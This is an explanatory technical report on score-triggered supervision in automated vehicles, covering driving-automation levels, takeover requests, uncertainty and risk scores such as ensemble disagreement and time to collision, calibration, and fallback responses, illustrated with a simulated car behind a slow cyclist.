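# Score-triggered supervision in autonomous driving, and when a vehicle should hand control back

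## What is score-triggered supervision, and who does the supervising?

Score-triggered supervision checks an automated vehicle's driving when a score crosses a set threshold. Software computes the score as the vehicle drives, rating the vehicle's plan, the system's confidence or the risk of the situation. The planning software itself, another program, the driver or a remote employee can do the check. Checking only at these moments saves computing power and human attention, but the scheme misses a problem if the score doesn't cross the threshold in time.

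*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated car behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. The car's software plans to stay in the lane and follow at the cyclist's pace. This is lawful and no collision is imminent, but the cyclist has a car close behind and the person in the car is losing time, and both problems get worse the longer the car follows. The car keeps three running scores between 0 and 1 for compliance with lane rules, the cyclist's safety and comfort, and the driver's wish to make progress. When any score drops below its set level, the planner has to look for another path, which may briefly cross the centre line.

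The case contains a chain that recurs in every system of this kind: plan, score, comparison, response, outcome. The plan (engineers also call it a trajectory) is the path and speeds that the system intends to follow over the next few seconds. The comparison sets the score against a trigger level, or threshold. In the cyclist case the rule is that a trigger occurs at time $t$ if

$$R_i(x_t, u_t) < \tau_i \quad \text{for at least one party } i,$$

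where $R_i$ is the score for party $i$, $x_t$ describes the vehicle's position and motion, $u_t$ its acceleration and steering, and $\tau_i$ is the trigger level. One low score is enough. A perfect mark for lawfulness cannot make up for a poor one on the cyclist's behalf, as it could if the software averaged them. Other systems score risk instead of quality, and there the trigger comes when the number rises. The response is whatever the supervisor then does, and the outcome is what happens on the road. A fault at one link can undo good work at the others: an accurate score is of little use if the request it sets off reaches a driver who has fallen asleep.

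### Where in the software a score can arise

A driving system works in stages. Perception software turns raw data from cameras, radar and often laser scanners into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where those objects will be in the next few seconds. The planner picks a path and speeds that fit the predictions, and the controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) calls all this real-time work, including signalling and sounding the horn, the "dynamic driving task". The task does not include choosing the destination or departure time.

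Each stage can produce a score. Perception can output its confidence that the shape ahead is a bicycle, and prediction can output how widely the cyclist's possible paths spread. Software can measure a candidate plan's clearance from the bicycle before the car follows it, then rate the drive while the car is following it. Suryana and colleagues compute their scores at this last stage. In their system, a search algorithm generates a reference path, a controller follows it, and a supervision layer recomputes the scores at every time step from the vehicle's current state and control inputs.

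A score on a candidate plan can stop a bad manoeuvre before it begins, but it is only as good as the prediction it uses. A score on the driving itself measures what has already happened, such as seconds spent close behind the bicycle, so it can fall only after some of the harm or annoyance has occurred. Both are limited by the sensors. If perception has missed the cyclist altogether, the clearance score will not be low, because the software has no cyclist to measure from.

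### Who must respond when the system reaches its limit?

Engineers classify driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, using SAE International's standard *J3016* (2021). Only Levels 2, 3 and 4 need explaining for supervision, and they differ in who must respond when the system reaches its limit.

A limit can be a fault, such as a failed radar sensor. It can also be the edge of the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the system was designed for. This edge is not always exact. In one of SAE International's examples, a motorway system that needs visible lane lines can keep driving through a short stretch of worn paint by using its map and the car ahead. It alerts the driver to take over only if the lines stay hidden for longer.

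At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver is still driving and must watch the road and respond immediately to problems, perhaps without any warning. If a faulty brake pulls the car to the left in stop-and-go traffic, the driver has to notice it and correct the steering or switch the system off. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, which covers this class of product, also leaves responsibility with the driver because the system assists and never takes over the whole task. Drivers keep this role even when they are inattentive, so a driver who stops watching the road is neglecting it.

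At Level 3, the system does all the driving inside its domain, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road. That person must respond only to a takeover request or an evident failure of the vehicle, such as a burst tyre. SAE International calls the takeover request a "request to intervene", and UN rules call it a "transition demand". After making the request, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. If a radar sensor has failed, for instance, it slows down while the person gets ready. If nobody takes the wheel, the vehicle may bring itself to a controlled stop in its path. Some Level 3 systems can also pull onto a hard shoulder when one is free, but this does not make them Level 4 because they cannot do it everywhere in their domain.

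At Level 4 the system itself must respond to a fault such as a faulty brake, which a Level 2 driver would have to notice. It detects the pull, corrects for it and brings the car to a safe stop. This is a minimal risk manoeuvre, and SAE International calls the stable, stopped state at the end a minimal risk condition. The car may stop on a shoulder, at a depot or in its lane. The system may offer control to a passenger, who is free to ignore the offer. According to the online glossary *Driving Automation Definitions*, a person prompted to drive at Level 3 must do so to stay safe, while at Level 4 they must do so only to reach the destination.

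These levels describe features, and one car can have several. A driver might use a Level 2 system on country roads and a Level 3 system in motorway jams, with a different duty in each. Regulators also distinguish between the two. The global rules for automated driving systems that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 do not cover assisted systems, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

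### The four supervisors

The planner is the quickest supervisor. It already has the list of objects and the predictions, so it can compute a new plan, or replan, without waiting for anyone. Replanning uses the same information about the road that produced the rejected plan, so it can correct a poor choice among known options but can't detect an object that perception missed.

A second program can provide some independent supervision. It may apply its own fixed rules, use different sensors, or run a different kind of model, such as a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text. Depending on the design, it can veto a plan, choose between several, or trigger the brakes. A simple rule check is fast, but a large model can take so long that the scene changes before it produces an answer. The two programs are also less independent if they share a camera, because a dirty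 lens affects both.

The driver sees the road and feels the car move, and so notices a burst tyre before any message appears. The driver also has wider powers than any other supervisor in the vehicle, and can steer, brake, or give up the trip. But the driver may not be ready to act if the system has been driving for the last half hour. Either the driver or the system can start a takeover, the change from automated to manual driving. In one of the set-ups in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a takeover counts once the driver turns the wheel with more than a set torque, which also switches off the automation. That torque is also a trigger level, applied to the driver's action instead of the machine's plan.

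A remote employee sees what the vehicle's cameras capture and the network delivers, and can provide either remote assistance or remote driving. In remote assistance, the employee advises the vehicle's software, which still does all the driving, including any emergency stop. SAE International gives the example of a driverless car that stops for an object in its lane. An assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to go on. In another SAE example, the assistant supplies a new path around roadworks. In remote driving, the employee steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and can overrule the software.

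The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023) uses "triggers" for the conditions beyond a vehicle's design that lead it to request assistance, and describes assistance as guidance without direct control. The safety engineer Philip Koopman concludes in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safe operation. An assistant's job is to get a stuck car moving, and they should not be relied on to spot a child running into the road.

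### Watching, answering a call, and values in the score

"Human supervision" can refer to any of three arrangements, and a claim that holds for one may be false of another.

One kind of supervisor is a person who watches all the time, as a Level 2 driver does. SAE International reserves the verb "supervise" for drivers in this position, but this report also uses it for software. The driver needs no trigger, and must act when one fails to come. The job is no lighter when done remotely. The British standards body BSI (2023) counts it as remote driving when someone beyond line of sight monitors the road in order to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention, even if that person never touches a control. It excludes such interventions from its definition of remote assistance.

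Another kind of supervisor is a person who responds when the system alerts them. SAE International illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which people can react to without having watched it beforehand. A Level 3 user must be receptive in this sense, and so must a remote assistant waiting for a vehicle to request help. They may never see a problem the system doesn't flag, so their usefulness depends on the trigger. SAE International allows a Level 3 vehicle to call on someone outside it, who then becomes a remote driver. But the UN rules of 2026 require the fallback user to be inside the vehicle and in contact with the steering control before the system finishes switching off, according to *Automated Driving Roles*, another online glossary. A company's plan to route takeover requests to a control room would therefore fit SAE International's scheme but not the UN rules.

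In the third arrangement, no person is involved at the moment of decision. Suryana and colleagues start from "meaningful human control", a philosophical account on which people should remain responsible for what automated systems do. One of its conditions, called tracking, requires a system to respond to the reasons of the people concerned: the cyclist's wish for room, the driver's wish to arrive, and the policymaker's wish for order on the road. The researchers turned these reasons into formulas. If a score is too low when the car is behind the bicycle, no one is watching or gets a call. People made their choices earlier, when they decided whose reasons to include, which measurable quantities should represent them, and where to set the levels. The driver's score assumes a fixed amount of patience, so it is the same whether the actual occupant is late for a train or enjoying the view.

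### Right and wrong triggers

The system either triggers supervision or does not, and either outcome can be right or wrong depending on the quality of the plan, which gives four cases.

| | The plan was unacceptable | The plan was acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | **Hit.** The plan would squeeze the car past a cyclist as a lorry approaches. The score drops and the car stays behind the bicycle. | **False alarm.** An empty bag lies in the lane. The software rates it as a solid obstacle, and the car stops and calls for help. |
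| **No trigger** | **Miss.** Perception has not picked up a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus. The score stays high and the car keeps its speed. | **Correct silence.** The car follows another at a safe distance on a dry motorway and calls nobody. |

Filling in such a table for a real system requires a standard of "acceptable" that does not come from the score itself, and reasonable people can disagree about that standard. For the car behind the slow cyclist, the trigger was a false alarm if only a risk of collision makes a plan unacceptable, because following the bicycle was safe, but it was a hit if a long spell of close following is also unacceptable. Two teams with different standards could therefore log identical drives and report quite different false-alarm rates.

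The table also shows only whether the trigger fired when it should have, regardless of the outcome. A crash can still follow a hit if the driver takes the wheel too late, and a miss can be harmless if the pedestrian steps back. Because crashes are rare, researchers may use a more common event, such as a driver taking over unprompted, as a proxy for an unacceptable plan. This gives them far more cases to count, but it also includes drivers who only wanted a different lane.

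## What can the score measure?

No sensor measures how safe a plan is, so a score has to use a proxy that software can compute many times a second. The proxy may be how much the outputs of several models differ, whether one of the planner's candidate plans rates clearly above the rest, how unusual the scene is, or how physically close the vehicle is to a collision. Some systems combine several of these. Every proxy misses some unsafe plans and raises some false alarms.

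### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a group of neural networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. The networks usually give similar answers in situations that the training data cover well. Where the data are sparse, training doesn't make the networks agree, so their answers spread out. Software can measure this spread without knowing the right answer. If five networks propose steering angles of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees, the variance is 0.4. If they propose −6, 0, 2, 5 and 9 degrees, the average is still 2 degrees but the variance is 25.2.

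Disagreement mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in training that more data can fill. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the traffic, such as whether the driver ahead will turn left, and more data won't remove it.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, used human interventions to find a trigger level for ensemble disagreement. An earlier method, EnsembleDAgger, let a learning system drive only while its disagreement stayed below a threshold, but it offered no way to pick the threshold. In HG-DAgger, a partly trained ensemble drives while a human expert watches. The expert takes over when the situation looks unsafe, steers back to a safe one and returns control. These corrections become new training data. The software also logs the ensemble's disagreement at the moment of each takeover, which the researchers call "doubt". For an ensemble that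 outputs steering and speed, it is

$$d = \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\text{steering})^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\text{speed})^2}.$$

The trigger level is the average doubt over the last quarter of the logged takeovers. Kelly and colleagues left out the earlier ones because they involved less-trained networks, which behaved less like the finished system.

The task was to weave between stationary cars, about 30 metres apart, on a two-lane one-way road. The networks first copied 10,000 human control actions, then went through five rounds of supervised driving that each added up to 2,000 more. The researchers then started the finished system in simulated situations that scored above or below the trigger level. It had 0.6 collisions per kilometre from starts below the level and 7.5 from starts above it, and it left the road 0.6 and 12.1 times per kilometre, respectively. All the starts came from the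 same narrow range of speeds, angles and distances, so the score was separating fairly similar situations. When the researchers tripled the learned level, the software marked dangerous parts of the road as safe, and when they cut it to a third, the software marked safe parts as dangerous.

In tests with a real car among virtual obstacles, the HG-DAgger system drove five layouts without a collision or road departure. A system trained only to copy human driving had one collision and six departures. These runs tested the driving but not the trigger, which the researchers proposed as a signal for handing control to a more cautious controller. Because the learned trigger level is an average, it would have missed some of the logged takeovers, which happened when doubt was below that level.

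Ensembles are expensive, and *Mimir* (2025) points to the cost of training and deploying several models. One cheaper design, in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), puts several output layers on one shared network and measures how far apart their forecasts are. Another is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single network several times with a random share of its units switched off. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, used five runs of a simulated driving network and added two measures of disagreement:

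$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(V_k-\bar V)^2} \;+\; \left( H\!\left[\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\pi_k\right] - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} H[\pi_k] \right).$$

Here $V_k$ is run $k$'s estimate of how well the drive will go, $\bar V$ is the average estimate, and $\pi_k$ is run $k$'s set of probabilities for the possible actions. The entropy $H$ is high when the probability is spread over many actions. The part in large brackets measures how much the runs disagree, not how undecided each one is, so it is zero when all five give identical probabilities, even if those probabilities favour no action.

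Marvi and colleagues sorted about 113,000 simulated drives into ten equal groups by this score. The share that ended in a collision, off the road or short of the goal rose from 1.01% in the lowest group to 14.96% in the highest. The score ranks drives by difficulty, but about 85% of the drives in the highest group succeeded, and the lowest group contained more than 100 failures.

Disagreement can also stay low when something important is out of view. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) describes this problem in an ensemble that predicts what the car will observe next. If a parked van hides another vehicle but the visible road is simple, every network can predict the visible scene correctly, so their predictions match.

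### The planner's lack of a clear favourite

Many planners generate a set of candidate plans, score each one and follow the best. The spread of those scores costs almost nothing extra to compute. Schmidt, Fedurko and colleagues (2026), in *Expand-and-Prune*, first turn the candidates' scores $s_i$ into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, then calculate the normalised entropy $h$:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad h=-\frac{\sum_i p_i\log p_i}{\log N}.$$

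$N$ is the number of candidates and $T$ is a temperature that engineers choose. The entropy is 0 when one candidate's share is 1, and it is 1 when all the shares are equal. A simpler alternative is the margin, the gap between the two largest shares.

Suppose the car behind the slow cyclist can keep following, pass now, or pass after the next bend. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.36 and a margin of 0.85. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give an entropy of 0.98 and a margin of 0.05, and a trigger could then call for a second opinion. Schmidt and colleagues instead use the entropy to allocate computing power, sending more candidates to the next stage of refinement when it is high. *Decision-Making with Lightweight Confidence-Aware Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a threshold to the probabilities themselves, and its planner computes paths only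 for actions above that threshold.

Plain entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the candidate paths are. If two plans pass the cyclist on almost identical paths and split the share evenly, the entropy is high even though the choice hardly matters. The measure in *Trajectory Entropy* (2025) therefore includes the distances between paths, so paths that are close together give a low value.

A more serious weakness is that the shares are relative. Subtracting the same amount from every $s_i$ leaves every $p_i$ unchanged, so a planner with one poor candidate and nineteen terrible ones can appear as certain as a planner with one excellent candidate. The shares also depend on the temperature. If two candidates score 2 and 1, the better one gets a 73% share at $T = 1$ and a 98% share at $T = 0.25$, with no new information about the road. Mistakes made earlier in the software can also affect the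 planner. *SUPER-AD* (2025) gives examples in which overconfident perception misled the planner, which could not recognise or compensate for the uncertainty.

### Unfamiliarity of the scene

Software can also check the input before relying on the output. Engineers call an input "out of distribution" when it is unlike the training data, and a network's behaviour on such inputs is hard to predict. The system in *REDOUBT*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, combines this check with a separate one on the plan. It treats a situation as safe only if the scene is familiar and the decision is certain.

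Redoubt's first module uses latent flow matching. The planner already compresses each scene, with its vehicles, obstacles and map, into a list of numbers $z_1$. During training, a network learns a flow that gradually turns samples from a simple, known probability distribution into the compressed training scenes. For a new scene, the software runs the flow backwards to a starting point $z_0$ and calculates

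$$\log p_1(z_1) = \log p_0(z_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot u_t(z_t)\,dt.$$

The simple distribution $p_0$ is a mixture of bell curves, and $u_t$ is the velocity of the flow. The integral corrects for how much the flow spreads points out or squeezes them together. A low result means scenes like this were rare in training.

The second module estimates whether the plan will end in a collision or take the car off the drivable area. Its training data had no labels for such violations, so the researchers built a substitute from geometry. They covered the car's outline with circles of radius $R$ and measured the distance $d$ from each circle's centre to the nearest obstacle at each moment of the plan. The penalty for a circle is

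$$\varphi(d) = \max\left(0,\; e^{R-d}-1\right).$$

The obstacle penalty is zero while the circle is clear of the obstacle and grows steeply as they overlap. With a radius of 1 metre, the penalty is 0.65 when the centre is 0.5 metres from an obstacle and 6.4 when it is 1 metre inside. A similar penalty for leaving the drivable area grows linearly. The penalties over the whole plan add up to an "energy", and a network learns to predict whether this will exceed a set level. Both modules then combine their result with a measure of the planner's confidence in its candidates.

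Wang and colleagues tested Redoubt with four planners on nuPlan, a large dataset of recorded driving. They defined the more common half of nuPlan's 73 scenario types as familiar and trained the planners only on those. In simulations where other vehicles react to the car, the first module reached an AUROC of 82%, against 76% for the best competing method. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random unfamiliar scene as stranger than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. At a trigger level that let 95% of familiar scenes pass, 61% of unfamiliar scenes passed too. The second module reached an AUROC of 76% for collisions and 79% for leaving the drivable area. At a trigger level that caught 95% of the collisions, it also raised a false alarm on 58% of the collision-free drives.

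Together, the modules caught 90.5% of the situations that the researchers classed as unsafe, while two rival methods caught 55% and 66%. But the researchers classed every unfamiliar scene as unsafe, even if the car drove through it without a violation. Unfamiliar scenes without a violation accounted for 10.7 of the 90.5 percentage points. Familiar scenes with a violation, which an unfamiliarity check alone would miss, accounted for 1.2. Redoubt added only 3 to 11 milliseconds to each planning step.

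Unfamiliar scenes are often easy to drive through. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, trained a network to plan paths from driving in Singapore and tested it on driving in Boston. They scored each scene as

$$\text{competence} = \text{coverage} \times (1-\text{complexity}),$$

where coverage reflects how often the same combination of features, such as an intersection with a vehicle ahead, appeared in the training data. The correlation between this score and the network's errors was only about −0.1, which means it accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in error. In one low-scoring scene, the network correctly kept the car stationary behind the vehicle in front.

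Conversely, a common pattern of driving can still be hazardous, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*. Tailgating on a busy motorway is an obvious candidate, since the ordinary traffic used to train a network includes plenty of it.

A check on the scene can also miss a bad prediction about what happens next. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) describes a method that accumulates prediction errors over time, so that a run of moderately bad forecasts can raise an alarm. The alarm can come late, because software can measure a forecast's error only after the other road users have moved.

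### Time to collision and other physical risks

Physical scores measure the traffic and not the state of the model. Hayward proposed time to collision in 1972, and Li and colleagues place it in one of the oldest and most widely used families of risk measure. For a car following another, it is

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{v_{\text{follower}} - v_{\text{leader}}} \quad \text{if the follower is faster, and } \infty \text{ otherwise.}$$

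A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 30 metres behind one travelling at 14 metres per second, has a time to collision of 5 seconds. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines time to collision more generally as the earliest time at which the predicted positions of two road users meet, or infinity if they never do.

Time to collision is usually calculated by assuming that both vehicles keep their present speed, so it is infinite whenever the follower is not faster than the leader, however small the gap. In *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, Laughter (2026) found this in 51% of 745,540 moments of car-following, recorded from the air over an expressway in Nanjing. Laughter instead calculates what would happen if the leader braked now. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 22 metres apart, both can brake at 6 m/s², and the follower takes one second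 to react. When the leader brakes, the follower stops 2 metres short if it was holding a steady speed, but hits the leader if it was accelerating at 1 m/s². Time to collision is infinite in both cases. With the same braking and reaction values, 7.6% of the recorded moments in which the follower was not faster would have ended in a collision if the leader had braked.

Pedestrians are harder to score because they can stop or turn almost at once. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested several measures on simulated accidents, counting a pedestrian as critical if they could reach the car's path. Time to collision flagged only 3% of the critical pedestrians, though 99% of those it flagged were critical. The paper's own measure, which draws a zone around everywhere the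 pedestrian could soon be, flagged 45% of the critical pedestrians, and 96% of those it flagged were critical.

A short time to collision does not reliably mean danger. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), many encounters with times below 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers disagree about which values are dangerous, except when the values are very low.

### Combining cues: RAIL

A composite score can respond to problems that any single cue would miss. RAIL, which Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, presented in January 2026, covers both ordinary hazards and attacks on the car's electronics. It computes three cues between 0 and 1. The steering cue $r_s$ rises when the car's actual curve departs from the planned one, as it would if an attacker were injecting steering commands. The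 collision cue is $r_c = e^{-\text{TTC}/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the time scale, so it approaches 1 as a collision gets closer. The sensor cue $r_l$ rises when readings from the lidar, a laser scanner, stray from their normal pattern. RAIL combines them into an intrusion risk score:

$$\text{IRS} = 1-(1-0.3\,r_s)(1-0.4\,r_c)(1-0.3\,r_l).$$

This form, called a noisy-OR, treats each weighted cue as a separate chance of danger and calculates the chance that at least one danger is real. With the steering and sensor cues at 0.1, a collision cue of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25, which is below the trigger level of 0.3, and a collision cue of 0.8 gives 0.36, which is above it.

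The researchers intended a single strong cue to be enough to push the score past the trigger level, but with their weights only the collision cue can do this alone. A steering or sensor cue at its maximum gives exactly 0.3, which only equals the trigger level, so another cue must add to it. The score nominally ranges from 0 to 1, but the formula cannot give more than 0.71.

Above the trigger level, RAIL blends the planner's action $a$ with a safer action $\tilde a$:

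$$u=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\tilde a.$$

The safer action might limit the steering, add braking or cap the speed. A small learning algorithm chooses between these options using the three cues and its record of which choices avoided a human takeover. The weight $\alpha$ rises with the risk. If the planner wants to accelerate at 1 m/s² and the safer action is to brake at 3 m/s², a weight of 0.25 holds the speed steady and a weight of 0.75 brakes at 2 m/s². RAIL prevents sudden switches by smoothing the risk score and limiting how fast $\alpha$ can change.

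A person can take control at any time, whatever the score. The researchers do not specify a score at which the car must ask a person to take over. RAIL gives human takeovers high priority when it selects experience to learn from.

In ordinary driving in the MetaDrive simulator, RAIL performed about as well as HAIM-DRL, the closest competing method, which also learns from human corrections. Both completed 85% of test drives, with 0.75 safety violations per drive for RAIL and 0.76 for HAIM-DRL, compared with 0.03 for the human expert. RAIL did better than HAIM-DRL under attack. When the researchers injected false steering and acceleration commands, 34% of RAIL's drives ended in a collision or off the road, compared with 65% for HAIM-DRL, and a person took over in 37% of RAIL's drives, compared with 74% for HAIM-DRL. With fake lidar obstacles, the failure rates were 11% for RAIL and 20% for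 HAIM-DRL. In a second simulator, CARLA, RAIL completed 41% of drives and HAIM-DRL 38%, but RAIL had slightly more safety violations than HAIM-DRL and another competing method.

Wasif and colleagues also removed the cues one at a time. RAIL completed only 67% of ordinary drives without the collision cue but 83% without the sensor cue, so measuring unfamiliarity added little when nobody was attacking the car.

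Other composite scores rate the plan itself. *ReflexDiffusion* (2026) measures confidence in plans for fast cornering, partly by how well a plan obeys the physics of the turn and fits the road. If confidence is low, the system refines the plan again. The PDM score, which many planning benchmarks use, combines safety with progress and comfort.

### How a model can be confident and wrong

Suppose a planner has learned only from recordings made in a city where drivers flash their headlights to let someone turn in front of them. In a second city, a flash means that the driver isn't going to stop. The car is waiting to turn across traffic there when an oncoming driver flashes, and the planner chooses to turn. Every network in an ensemble agrees, because they all learned from the same recordings. The turn has by far the largest share of the probability among the candidate maneuvers. The scene is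 also familiar, since the training data are full of flashing headlights and turning cars.

A time to collision calculated by assuming constant speeds could still reveal the mistake, because it does not depend on the prediction that the other driver will slow down. It helps to combine cues that fail for different reasons, so a second ensemble trained on the same city would not be useful here.

Wang and colleagues show a related failure that the unfamiliarity check does catch. A vehicle must turn across traffic with no signal to stop the other vehicles. The training data contained no turns of this type, yet the planner was certain of its decision, so a check on its certainty alone would have passed it.

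### What calibration means

A score is calibrated if its values match how often things go wrong. Of all the moments that it rates at a 10% chance of failure, about 10% should end in failure:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{score}=s)=s.$$

Most raw scores are not probabilities at all. A variance of 25.2 in the steering angle shows strong disagreement, but nobody can read a chance of crashing from it. Engineers therefore fit a curve that converts the raw score into a probability, using drives whose outcomes they know. Marvi and colleagues did this for their dropout score with 1,000 maps from the training set and checked the result on 10,000 new ones. They measured the expected calibration error, which sorts the drives into groups by predicted risk and averages the gap between predicted and actual failure rates:

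$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{actual rate}_b-\text{predicted rate}_b\,\bigr|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of drives in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. The error was 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

A small calibration error does not make a score useful for a trigger. Fewer than 4% of these simulated drives failed, and a score that gave every drive that same overall failure rate would be almost perfectly calibrated but could not pick out a dangerous drive. The nearly fifteenfold difference in failures between the dropout score's lowest and highest groups is better evidence for it.

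A score can also rank situations correctly without being calibrated. Li and colleagues argue that a collision warning mainly needs the right ranking, and they train their risk score on pairs of moments in which one is known to be more dangerous. Doubling every value of such a score leaves the warnings unchanged if the trigger level doubles too. HG-DAgger's doubt threshold relies on ranking in the same way. Engineers need actual probabilities to weigh the risk of continuing against the risk of braking hard or handing over to a driver.

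Calibration also holds only in conditions like those in which engineers measured it. The headlight planner could be well calibrated in the first city, where 98% of the turns it rates as 98% safe go well. In the second city, it would give the same rating to turns that often end in a crash.

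## What does the vehicle do when a plan scores too low?

A low score shows only that a plan may be bad, so the system also needs a way to respond. The options range from following another path the planner has already computed to asking a person for help. The milder responses are quick and barely change the trip.

### Responses from mild to severe

The mildest response is to pick another candidate from the planner's list. If a check rejects "pass the cyclist now", the car can follow the next-best candidate, "pass after the bend", within milliseconds. This doesn't help if all the candidates share a fault, such as a wrong prediction about an oncoming lorry.

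The system can then replan, but the planner will probably find the same path again unless something changes first, such as the positions of other road users or the penalty for crossing a line.

A bigger step is to switch to a simpler planner, an arrangement engineers call a Simplex architecture. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in. The backup planner is slower or clumsier, but engineers can verify what it does. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), for example, the backup drives 40% slower, keeps a 5-metre following distance and never changes lanes. The backup's triggers never fired on the benchmark, so the tests did not show how well it works.

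The car can also slow down or stop, with or without a backup planner. To stop, it needs a safe place and must give the traffic behind enough warning, but it doesn't need a good plan for the rest of the trip.

Finally, the system can ask a person for help. A person may understand the scene far better than the software, but needs at least a few seconds to respond, and handing control to the driver is itself risky. The system therefore can't always try the responses in order of severity, because if a collision is one second away, it has to brake first.

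The vehicle must also be able to carry out any response at the moment it is triggered. The planner in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) adjusts its normal driving so that a fallback can always bring the vehicle to a safe region within a set number of steps. *Fading Expert Guidance* (2023) describes an overtaking system that switches to one of three simple controllers when it detects that its main planner has no feasible path.

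### Replanning for human reasons: the Delft framework

Suryana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology chose replanning as the response to a low score in their framework for the car behind the slow cyclist. The framework has a separate score for each of three stakeholders, a policymaker, the cyclist and the driver. Each score is 1 while the car stays within certain limits and decays exponentially once the car crosses them.

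The policymaker's score stands for traffic law, which forbids using the oncoming lane on this road. If $d$ is the car's distance in metres from the centre line, counted as negative in the oncoming lane, then

$$R_{\text{policymaker}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d > 0,\\ e^{0.2\,d} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A car one metre over the line scores 0.82.

The cyclist's score combines safety and comfort. It depends on the gap $g$ between the car and the bicycle, and on the total time $t_c$ that the car has spent within 8 metres:

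$$R_{\text{cyclist}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g > 8,\\ e^{-0.2\,(8-g)}\; e^{-0.2\,\max(0,\;t_c-5)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A car that has followed 7 metres behind for 7 seconds scores 0.82 for distance and 0.67 for time. Multiplying these gives a score of 0.55. The distance term in the original paper has its two distances in the wrong order, which would make the score rise as the car came closer. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) give the term correctly in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*.

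The driver's score measures impatience. If $t_d$ is the total time that the car has spent within 12 metres of the bicycle, then

$$R_{\text{driver}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g > 12 \text{ or } t_d < 10,\\ e^{-0.2\,(t_d-10)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The trigger level is 0.7 for all three. The constant 0.2 sets how fast the scores fall, and the researchers chose it for the experiment. Because $e^{-0.2 \times 1.78} = 0.7$, a score falls to the trigger level when a single term is 1.78 metres or 1.78 seconds past its limit.

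Two other programs do the driving. The planner uses A*, a standard search method, to join short ready-made movements into the path with the lowest total cost:

$$J = w_1 J_{\text{length}} + w_2 J_{\text{smoothness}} + w_3 J_{\text{obstacles}} + w_4 J_{\text{traffic rules}}.$$

Normally the weight $w_4$ is so large that the search avoids the oncoming lane as if it were an obstacle. A model predictive controller then follows the path. At every time step, it uses a model to predict the car's motion over the next few moments and finds the acceleration and steering that keep the car close to the path without abrupt changes.

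### The overtaking case, second by second

At the start of the simulation, the planner produces a smooth path to the goal in the car's own lane. The car catches up with the cyclist, and the controller slows it to avoid a collision. The gap opens, the car accelerates, and the gap closes again. This stop-and-go driving continues for the first 11 seconds.

The driver's score starts to fall at about 10 seconds. Suryana and colleagues report that it drops below 0.7 at 11.5 seconds and triggers a new plan. Calculating the score by hand gives a slightly different time. Even if the car was within 12 metres of the bicycle from the very start, the score at 11.5 seconds is

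$$R_{\text{driver}} = e^{-0.2\,(11.5-10)} = e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74,$$

which is still above the trigger level. The formula reaches 0.7 at 11.8 seconds. The difference is too small to affect the outcome.

The cyclist's tolerance is shorter than the driver's, so if the car had stayed within 8 metres, the cyclist's score would have caused the trigger after 6.8 seconds. Since the driver's score fell first, the car must have spent several seconds between 8 and 12 metres back.

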